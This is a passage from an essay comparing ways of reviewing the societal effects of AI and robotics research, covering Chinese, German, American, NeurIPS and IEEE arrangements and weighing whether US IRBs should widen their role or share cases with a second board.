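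A team applying for review must now describe its algorithms and data, the products it expects to make, the fields where people will use them, and the groups they are for. It must also assess the ethical risks of those uses. The reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Consent is not on this list, but the 2023 measures still govern anything the new ones leave out, so volunteers should keep their protection.

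Institutions that lack a suitable committee can use a regional service center, which may also offer training and advice. A center is not allowed to carry out both the first and second review of the same project. These centers could help small companies, though a center that depends on fees from applicants might not want a reputation for refusing them.

The three AI entries on the 2023 list reappear almost unchanged. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) notes that these entries trigger further review but do not formally classify AI systems by risk.

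A listed project may, however, skip the second review if it already falls under China's rules on registering or approving recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI services, provided that those rules include ethical requirements. The industry ministry says this reduces the burden on companies. As a result, a commercial chatbot with millions of users may avoid the second review, while a university's unreleased model has to go through it. The chatbot's developer still has to satisfy the other regulator, which may focus mainly on what the chatbot says rather than on how the research was done.

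According to SESEC, the AI measures contain no penalties of their own, so officials must rely on existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research. It is too early to say how strictly they will apply them. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that provinces with national AI pilot zones would try the system first. Their tasks include guiding institutions in setting up committees and exploring how to build service centers, so many places may not yet have the reviewers the measures describe.

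In November, China also founded a national society for the ethics of science and technology at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) says the society will work on standards, training and advice. This work could make committees' decisions more consistent, but the society does not review research itself. The 2023 measures require committees to make their procedures public but not their decisions, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether committees ever refuse work that the government wants.

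### Germany's second committees

Germany keeps the two kinds of review separate. In 2014, the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees for security-relevant research, and they updated the recommendations in 2022. These committees work alongside the ordinary ethics committees, which continue to protect participants.

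The new committees consider research, with or without human participants, whose results other people could directly misuse to cause serious harm, for example to life, freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Researchers who think a project may raise such a danger can ask the committee for an opinion. The foundation also expects applicants to address serious risks of misuse in their proposals.

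The committees mainly advise, and researchers remain responsible for deciding what to do. This fits a country whose constitution protects freedom of research, but a determined researcher can usually ignore the advice unless the university or a funder acts on it. The system also relies on researchers to notice possible misuse themselves, because an engineer who has never thought about who else might want gait-recognition software will not ask a committee about it.

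The word "misuse" further limits what the German committees cover. They would be a natural place to discuss a criminal who uses the software to stalk someone, but less obviously a nursing home that buys feeding arms to save on staff. Even if its residents end up eating alone, the home is using the arms much as their makers intended. The European and Chinese reviews can consider both cases because they also cover the effects of ordinary use.

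### The American research-ethics provision

Congress came close to creating something similar for federal grants. The research ethics section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to revise its instructions to applicants within two years, so that proposals would have to take account of ethical and societal considerations. Applicants could describe the foreseeable risks to society, including products that might cause significant harm by accident or design, and explain how they would reduce those risks. The NSF could then weigh these considerations when awarding grants.

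The provision would not have changed the work of IRBs. A team working with volunteers would still have needed its board's approval under the Common Rule, and the foundation would have considered the effects on society separately. The provision also did not require a special ethics panel, so the scientists who normally review proposals might have judged the statements, although they may know no more about care homes or policing than the applicants.

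The two years ended in August 2024. That fall, NSF was still asking the public how to include such considerations in proposals and their review. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024), scholars connected with Stanford's review used its record to argue that NSF should promote ethical and societal reflection in its grantmaking. By the middle of 2025, NSF had apparently not introduced the requirement.

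The delay matters because the NSF supports computer science and robotics at hundreds of universities. If the NSF required a statement from every applicant, a team could not avoid the requirement by moving to another university, though it could still go to a company or the military.

### Review at a machine-learning conference

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has required authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper since 2021. The 2025 version has separate questions on broader impacts and IRB approval, and authors can answer that either does not apply. A team that has built a face generator from existing data may have nothing to report about an IRB, but it should still discuss deepfakes.

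The question on broader impacts covers positive and negative effects on society. Under the guidelines, authors should consider harm that could occur when a system works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. The guidelines focus on direct paths to harm. For example, a paper that improves an image generator should mention disinformation, but a paper on a faster way to train neural networks in general need not mention that someone could use it to train an image generator. This limit is sensible for a ten-page paper, but it means that nobody has to discuss the combined effect of many general improvements.

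The question on IRB approval also covers the risks to participants and whether the researchers disclosed them. The conference accepts an equivalent review under the rules of the authors' own country or institution. The *HABIT* team used this option for its internal review. The conference needs this flexibility because its authors come from many countries and some work for companies without an IRB. But a "yes" on the checklist does not necessarily mean that an independent committee reviewed the study.

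A reviewer who finds an ethical problem can flag the paper, and the conference then asks separate ethics reviewers to comment. These reviewers may consider both how the researchers treated participants and how the results might affect others. They can recommend changes, but the program chairs decide whether to accept the paper. The conference does not reject a paper solely for an honest "no" on the checklist, because doing so would encourage authors to answer "yes" falsely.

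Review at this stage comes too late to protect the participants. If the feeding arm has injured a volunteer, rejecting the paper does not undo the injury. Reviewers also depend largely on what the authors tell them. They can notice that an appendix lacks the promised consent details, as with *RoboAlign-R1*, but they cannot easily check whether a volunteer felt free to refuse.

Reviewers have more influence over what happens next. They can ask the authors to withhold a trained model, remove identifiable photographs from a dataset, or state clearly that a system has not worked for some groups. These measures may fail if the team has already posted its paper and code online, as many teams do before they submit. Authors can also take a rejected paper elsewhere.

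The checklist probably helps most before anyone submits a paper. A graduate student who expects a question about IRB review may contact the board at the start of a project, when a review can still protect people. Conference reviewers cannot have the same effect on classified or commercial work that nobody plans to publish.

### Robotics and autonomous weapons

Research on a topic as serious as weapons can fall outside every review that depends on human subjects. For example, a team that works entirely in simulation can train a drone to choose and attack targets without going to an IRB.

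The Robotics and Automation Society, part of the engineering association IEEE, has a Research and Practice Ethics Committee. In *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021) announced a University of Pennsylvania effort to help the committee develop a position on autonomous weapons for the society's leaders to endorse. Prominent roboticists had already signed open letters calling for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control, but Miracchi and colleagues thought a position from the whole discipline would have more impact. They wanted working groups to draft ethical guidelines for designers and to advise governments on technical questions, such as what human control requires.

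A workshop followed at the society's main conference in May 2022. About 60 people attended in person and 15 online, according to *Report on the ICRA’22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton, 2022). The speakers disagreed about what limits to set. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argued that restrictions on using weapons typically come too late, so people must also consider restricting their development. Christopher Korpela, a colonel who directed robotics research at the US Military Academy, described possible benefits: precision weapons can carry smaller explosive charges, and machines can take risks to gather better information about who is a legitimate target.

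Ruzena Bajcsy, a robotics pioneer and member of the society's ethics committee, believed that refusing military money does not free a researcher from responsibility, because so much modern technology has depended on that money. She thought roboticists had a particular duty to tell their sponsors what does not work. Participants in the discussion groups also wanted the field to reward honest reporting of technical limitations. Such reporting would be useful whatever one thinks of the weapons, since a commander who overestimates a drone's ability to recognize civilians may kill some of them.

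Companies can set limits too. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers from arming Spot, its four-legged robot, and a buyer who does loses the warranty and access to updates. That may deter a police department that needs the updates, but not an army that can maintain the robot or build its own.

The workshop's organizers wanted, in the long term, to propose to the ethics committee how robotics could contribute to the governance of autonomous weapons. They did not propose that the committee approve or refuse individual projects. A position from the society could still help a student decide whether to join a weapons project, or help an engineer who wants to refuse to work on one, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the project.

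### The rules compared

The table separates stopping the work from withholding money or publication, since a team can often find another funder or conference.

| Rules | What triggers review | Who reviews | Can they stop the project? | Participants and society together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | A grant application; serious or complex issues lead to a full assessment | Outside experts for the European Commission | No, but a project without clearance gets no grant | Yes, though local committees also review participants |
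| China's general and AI measures | Research on people, their data or animals, or a topic that poses ethical risks | The institution's committee or a service center, plus government-appointed experts for listed topics | Yes; they can refuse it, and the committee or center can suspend or end it later | Yes |
| German committees for security-relevant research | Results that others could directly misuse to do serious harm | A committee at the research institution | Usually not; the committee gives advice | No; ordinary ethics committees protect participants |
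| US CHIPS and Science Act | A grant application, once the NSF puts the provision into effect | The NSF and its scientific reviewers | No, but the NSF could refuse the grant | No; IRBs protect participants |
| NeurIPS | Submission of a paper; a flag leads to ethics review | Ethics reviewers, with the program chairs deciding | No, but the chairs can reject the paper | Separate questions on the checklist, but the same ethics reviewers |
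| Robotics and Automation Society's work on weapons | Nothing triggers review of a single project | Nobody; the ethics committee may help develop a position | No | No; the work concerns the effects of weapons, not study participants |

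## A wider IRB or a second board

In China, a single committee reviews both how researchers treat their participants and how a project may affect society. Germany assigns these reviews to separate committees. An American university that wants to review the wider effects of its AI research could follow either model, by expanding its IRB's role or by setting up a second board.

The long-range effects clause limits how far an IRB's review can widen, because an IRB may not count the effects of applying a finding among the risks of research. Most proposals for a wider IRB keep the clause and add questions that an IRB can arguably ask already.

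### Three ways to ask more of an IRB

Microsoft set up an ethics review program for its researchers in 2013. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how the company built a review framework and submission system around the needs of people who do research on the web. The program also supports an IRB registered with the federal government since 2017, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*.

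Outsiders have treated Microsoft's program as a model for ethics review that looks beyond research participants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), an early version of the paper on Stanford's review, praised the program's "more expansive view" and called such a view rare. PRIM&R reported that Stanford had modeled its panel on the program. Microsoft describes the program more narrowly, as a way to protect the rights and welfare of people who contribute to its academic research.

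Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) shows the wider concern more clearly. Researchers use it to think about the possible impacts of working with a particular dataset, and their answers may change how they do the research or describe its limitations. A team that trains a face detector on public photographs could use the questions even if it has no human subjects. But under the instructions, researchers make the decisions themselves and consult the IRB separately. The questions are in effect a self-assessment alongside Microsoft's IRB, so their value depends heavily on how conscientiously researchers answer them.

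The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, tried adding questions to the IRB application. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) lists eight of them. Some concern participants, such as what the AI will decide or recommend about them and whether the consent process mentions it. Others go further and require researchers to explain how their training data represent the population the tool is meant for and how they will limit bias. Researchers who use veterans' data to build a commercial product must also say what veterans will get in return.

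These questions cover people outside the study, but mostly the benefits to them. Researchers describe how the tool will help veterans in general, while the question about risks is about the project and its subjects, and applies only if the AI's decisions will affect participants. If the feeding-arm team filled in the form, the question about representative data would reveal the problem with training only on healthy students, but none of the eight questions would bring up the possibility that the arm makes meals lonelier.

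The VA piloted the questions at four sites. Makridis and colleagues describe one case in detail, a study of a blood test for lung cancer. The sponsor's name and the project's name both contained "AI", so the board used the questions to ask what the AI did. After several rounds of correspondence, the board learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study, tried another site, and later closed it there too. The questions were useful, but mainly for exposing a vague application. In Kansas City, reviewers used them on four of seven AI studies and liked them. Makridis and colleagues report no case in which the questions reduced a harm to anyone outside a study.

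Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, complain that the VA questions give reviewers no criteria for judging the answers and treat a project in the same way however far it has advanced. Under their own framework, scrutiny increases as the AI gets closer to affecting people. Before development begins, the team states what the system does, whom it is for, where people will use it, and which decisions nobody may base on it. The project then goes through three stages, and needs the IRB's approval to move from one to the next:

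1. **Training.** The system learns from existing data and nobody acts on its output. The IRB examines privacy, consent, the scientific design, and whether the data suit the intended users. The feeding-arm team might train software on old recordings of meals to predict when someone is ready for a bite.
2. **Testing.** People examine the output but do not use it to make real decisions. The IRB looks at accuracy and at bias between groups. A carer might feed a resident as usual while the software records when it would have offered the fork.
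3. **Real use within a study.** The output now affects people. The IRB requires a way to override the system, a plan for monitoring it, thresholds for stopping the study, and a plan for switching the system off at the end. The robot feeds the residents.

This goes further beyond participants than the VA questions do. In the third stage, the board also considers people expected to act on the AI's output, such as teachers and school counselors, and dangers such as stigma or the use of a tool outside its approved purpose. Much of this is compatible with the long-range effects clause because the harm would occur during a study. For example, a trial of a robot in a care home could show that residents have less company at meals before anybody sells the robot.

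When the research ends, the institution that deploys the system takes over, and the IRB has no say in how a nursing home, for example, uses a robotic arm. The framework also covers only systems that researchers develop with human data, so a team that trains a drone in simulation would never enter the first stage.

Eto and colleagues presented the framework to more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls a three-stage framework of this kind an emerging gold standard. Most of the evidence that the framework works is grateful comments and reports that reviewers feel more confident. Eto and colleagues criticized the VA pilot for relying on much the same kind of evidence.

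None of these proposals requires a change to the Common Rule. In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025) asked whether the rule should change, and argued that researchers should tell participants about possible group harm when seeking consent. The article drew 15 commentaries and an editorial (MRCT Center, 2025). In the editorial, *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a person cannot escape group harm by refusing to take part if other members of the group agree. For example, someone whose dialect confuses depression software gains nothing by keeping her own voice out of the training data.

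### A committee modeled on biosafety

In 2014 the legal scholar Ryan Calo called for a Federal Robotics Commission to oversee "software that can harm". A year later, Marchant and Wallach proposed a coordinating committee for several new technologies, including robotics and AI. In 2018 Calvo and Peters argued that studies of AI surveillance need ethics review. Jordan (2019) complained that such calls lacked a design for the board, and supplied one in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

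Jordan based the design mainly on institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments with engineered genetic material. How closely they scrutinize an experiment depends on how dangerous it is, whether or not it has human subjects. An AI committee would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member from outside the institution. It would have about as much power as an IRB and would send the riskiest projects to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorize. Jordan also wanted a public database of projects and, as AI became more capable, a committee member to represent the AI systems.

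The level of review would depend on the project:

- none for classroom demonstrations on isolated systems, or for research on the characteristics of AI that anyone can buy;
- notice to the committee before a laboratory reverse-engineers an existing system;
- the committee's approval before the first tests of a new autonomous product that has no direct contact with people;
- approval from both the committee and the IRB, with federal advice, before a pilot with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting;
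- review by both the local and the federal committee for tests on people in uncontrolled settings, and for the most dangerous systems, such as those without a reliable way to shut them down.

This design would catch important projects that never reach an IRB. Jordan classifies surveillance systems and tools that could make weapons more capable as dual-use research, which should preferably go to the federal committee. The gait-recognition software and the simulated drone would both qualify.

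Jordan's proposal suits the feeding arm less well. It ranks autonomous systems largely by how dependent people may become on them, from robot vacuum cleaners at the bottom to fully autonomous humanoids at the top. A person who eats with the arm will depend on it, but they already depended on a carer. The ranking leaves out the carer's job and the resident's company at meals. The exemption for commercial AI also looks dated, because a researcher can now buy access to a language model and study how well it persuades people.

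The closest university equivalents in 2025 and 2026 were Stanford's panel, which cannot forbid a project, and Germany's committees for security-relevant research, which mainly advise. Some companies have also created separate reviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British report on ethics committees, describes one company that sends AI work without human subjects through a separate process. Reviewers consider how the work might affect society and whether it fits the company's public commitments. Companies disclose so little about such reviews that it is hard to know how many still run them, or how often a project fails review.

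### What researchers and committees report

For *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel, Chubb and Derrick interviewed ten British and eight Canadian researchers who used AI to study population health. When asked about the ethics of their own research, all 18 talked at length about data governance, such as protecting privacy and storing records safely. One had no serious concerns, mainly because the data were anonymous. Just over half mentioned biased data. Only two said an ethics committee had ever asked about the AI software.

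The researchers worried more about what their systems might do once people used them, but they saw this as separate from what ethics committees handled. All of them felt some responsibility for it but said they had little help or incentive to act on it, since journals and funders rewarded novelty more than careful testing. One said that if taking responsibility is voluntary, "no-one will do it". Samuel and colleagues concluded that a body should support ethical decisions about how research is used, but left open whether existing committees could do so.

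The American clause does not apply to British and Canadian committees. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the United States is the only country that prohibits its committees from considering the downstream consequences of research. If committees elsewhere concentrate on data anyway, deleting the clause would probably not be enough to make American IRBs consider those consequences.

The Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops with 42 people from universities and companies in May 2021 and interviewed eight experts. It found that many committees lack the expertise, training and time to review AI research well. Members are often unpaid volunteers, and several participants described the work as thankless. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) found similar complaints in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, a review of 28 papers published from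 2016 to 2021.

These three sources agree partly because the other two draw on Samuel's work. Their evidence also predates ChatGPT, which introduced almost every committee member to language models. Committees may know more now, but using a chatbot does not teach anyone to predict how a government will use gait-recognition software.

Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, were more optimistic. They analyzed one institution's ethics applications for AI-related research and concluded that the existing kind of committee can help researchers think through the issues. They recommended building any new guidance into that system. However, applications only show how a committee handles projects that researchers have to submit. Knight and colleagues also cite a US survey in which respondents from 63 institutions gave mixed answers about whether their IRBs could assess AI projects.

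### The case for a wider IRB, claim by claim

The argument for giving the job to IRBs depends on roughly these claims:

1. Somebody besides the researchers should examine AI projects for harm to outsiders before the work begins.
2. IRBs see, or could see, the projects that need examining.
3. IRB members can judge such harm, or can find people who can.
4. The extra work would not weaken the protection of participants.
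5. An IRB has the authority to act on what it finds.

Waeiss and colleagues have doubts even about the first. They argue that researchers must be the main safeguard, because nobody else is present at every stage, and that formal review tempts them to leave ethics to the reviewers. This is a reasonable warning about what review can achieve, but the people Samuel and colleagues interviewed already felt responsible and still did not know what to do about it. Talking with a reviewer could help researchers who are willing to act, and requiring the conversation also brings in some who are unwilling.

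The second claim raises the biggest problem for a wider IRB. The simulated drone and many projects with scraped photographs have no human subjects, so adding questions to the IRB's form would not get them reviewed. A university could still require every AI project to go to its IRB, but the board would then be reviewing different projects, by different criteria, under the university's own rules. It would in effect be a second board, though sharing an office and staff could save money.

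An IRB that lacks technical knowledge can fairly easily remedy this by inviting a specialist or using Eto and colleagues' reference tool, which lists the usual risks for each kind of AI system. Predicting how a care home will use a robot requires knowing about staffing and residents' lives, which the programmers on a new AI committee might also lack. Jordan's committee would need a carer or a sociologist before it could say much about the feeding arm.

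People familiar with one kind of harm may also miss others. A researcher interviewed by Samuel and colleagues recalled a joint meeting of a medical and a behavioral IRB. The behavioral members were uneasy because the proposal reminded them of Big Brother, but the medical members saw no problem, since nobody was getting an experimental drug. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people trained to look for injuries to participants may not notice surveillance. A new board could include members who would notice it, and so could an IRB that was willing to change its membership.

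In an editorial, Waeiss and colleagues describe IRBs as overburdened and short of resources, with members who do not always know the rules they apply. Two of the group helped to create Stanford's panel, so they have an interest in the alternative to a wider IRB, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found similar problems.

Reviewing AI projects would take the same amount of reading whether a wider IRB or a second board did it. If a university had 1,000 AI projects a year and two people spent an hour on each, the reading would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. With a second board, a cancer trial would not have to wait while the IRB discussed how a chatbot might affect elections. But a project that needed both approvals would have to wait for the slower one.

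Waeiss and colleagues write that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants. They use this to argue against expanding the IRB, but it is an equally good reason not to copy the IRB when designing a new review process.

### Who may judge a topic

An IRB has authority over a study because the participants bear risks so that others can learn something. Most people agree that someone should check that participants are safe and have consented. It is much less clear what entitles a committee to decide that nobody at a university should work on gait recognition.

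People at the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops disagreed strongly about whether a committee should be able to reject a proposal because of its effects on society. Some thought research institutions should not decide which research is appropriate on those grounds, and researchers would come to see the committee as police. Others expected a few projects to be so dangerous that ignoring the danger would be absurd.

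Several companies have announced topics they will not work on. After employees protested against a military contract, for example, Google promised not to build AI weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. Many academics at the workshops said that their institutions avoid such lists because they fear infringing academic openness. This is understandable, since a university is supposed to let its members follow unpopular ideas. But academic freedom does not oblige a university to supply money, laboratories and its name to every project.

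Outside members would make a board's judgment easier to accept. An IRB must have at least one, and Jordan's committee would too, but none of the corporate committees the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to had any. One outsider among seven is easy to outvote, but even a single nurse's aide could tell the others things they did not know about mealtimes. Members of the public can also help judge whether a project serves the public good, as they do on the panel that reviews requests to use the SAIL Databank, which holds health and other records on the population of Wales. The panel's task is easier in one respect, because it controls a particular set of records rather than a whole line of research.

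Researchers also need to know in advance what a board will object to. A 2011 literature survey cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that IRBs reached very different decisions about similar projects, with some approving them unchanged, some demanding substantial restrictions, and others rejecting them. Those IRBs had a regulation in common, so boards without agreed principles for judging effects on society would probably differ even more.

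Jordan proposes fixing the categories in advance, as biosafety committees do. Fixed categories make decisions more predictable, but they go out of date, as the exemption for commercial AI already has. A board could publish its decisions with reasons, so that later applicants could rely on precedent. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly recommends a collection of past cases that committee members and researchers can consult.

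### Boards for show

A review of the consequences of research can also exist mainly to protect the institution that runs it. In 2020 Google began sending papers on sensitive topics, such as face analysis and race, to its legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least three reported cases, reviewers told researchers to "strike a more positive tone" or remove references to Google's products. The Ada Lovelace Institute also reports that the company would not let one of its researchers publish a paper critical of large language models, which were important to its search engine.

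Supporters of a wider IRB can argue that an established board overseen by a federal regulator is less likely to exist just for show. This is a fair point where the Common Rule applies, but the regulator would have no authority to check how well the board judged effects on society. An IRB may also care about its institution's image. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research finding that a wish to avoid embarrassment sometimes drove university committees' decisions. Adding a few questions to a form can also be for show, particularly if nobody has decided what would count as a bad answer.

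Whether a review is sincere probably depends less on which board conducts it than on whether the board can delay a project, whether outsiders take part, and whether anyone checks the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that committees revisit a sample of projects two or three years after publication to see who used the work and whether the harms reviewers feared occurred. Without such checks, a university cannot know whether its reviewers predict harm well.

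### How two boards could share a case

Waeiss and colleagues warn that new regulatory bodies often communicate badly and apply rules unevenly, which makes it easier for a problem to fall between two boards. The Ada Lovelace Institute passes on a warning from Ferretti and colleagues about overlapping committees that confuse researchers and duplicate work. Jordan recommended that the AI committee collaborate with the IRB but did not work out how. One possible procedure is this:

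1. Every AI project enters through the same short form, whether or not it has human subjects. Trained staff, not the researchers, decide where it goes.
2. The IRB takes harm to participants from the study, the second board takes harm from using the results, and the safety office takes dangerous machinery. If a risk belongs to both boards, the staff name one of them in writing to take the lead.
3. The second board looks first, while the team is applying for money and can still change the design. The IRB reviews the study once there is a detailed plan.
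4. Each board sends its conditions to the other before they take effect.
5. The second board looks again before the team releases a model, a dataset or a product design.

The fourth step matters because one board's remedy can create work for the other. If the second board asks the feeding-arm team to record who sits with residents at meals, the team will gather new information about residents and perhaps their visitors, so the IRB has to approve the change. The boards may also make conflicting requests. The IRB may ask the team to delete its videos within a month, while the second board wants to keep them to test whether the arm works for people with tremors. The IRB should prevail on how researchers treat participants, since nobody at the university may approve what it has refused. The second board could still advise against releasing the arm until the team had tested it another way.

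Some participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which one ethics committee has specialized sub-committees. This would keep the staff and records together and let the university choose different people for the two kinds of question. In the United States, the sub-committee on social effects would still have to make its decisions separately from the IRB.

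### Refusing a project and advising on it

Many of the objections to topic-level review are really objections to letting a board refuse.

| Argument | If the board can refuse | If the board only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers lack competence | Serious: a mistake can end good research | Less serious: researchers can ignore bad advice |
| Reviewers have too much work | Serious: refusals also need written reasons and appeals | Still serious: someone has to read every project |
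| Review threatens academic freedom | Serious, especially if researchers have no other source of support | Weak, unless ignoring the advice costs them money |
| Nobody is entitled to judge a topic | Serious | Weak: colleagues may always give an opinion |
| Decisions are unpredictable | Serious | Mild: conflicting advice is annoying but does not stop the work |
| A project may fall between two boards | Equally serious | Equally serious |
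| The review is for show | Less likely, if the board sometimes refuses | More likely, since nobody has to listen |

Advice is therefore much easier to justify, and either kind of board could give it. Meeder, whom Kusterbeck interviewed about group harm, thinks a board should help researchers reduce the harm, and that people are wrong to assume it wants to disapprove their studies. Some people at the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops favored an even weaker requirement, under which researchers would write a statement about the effects on society but the committee wouldn't have to evaluate it. That would avoid nearly every objection in the middle column, but a team could meet the requirement with platitudes.

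Advice is not enough for someone who thinks that a project, such as the gait-recognition software, should not happen at all. A university could let its board advise on every project but refuse only those on a short, published list, and researchers could appeal a refusal. Researchers would then know in advance which projects the board could refuse, and the board would not have to invent a standard for each case. But the university would have to agree to put gait recognition on the list before the team applied, and the people who want to build it would have a say in that decision.
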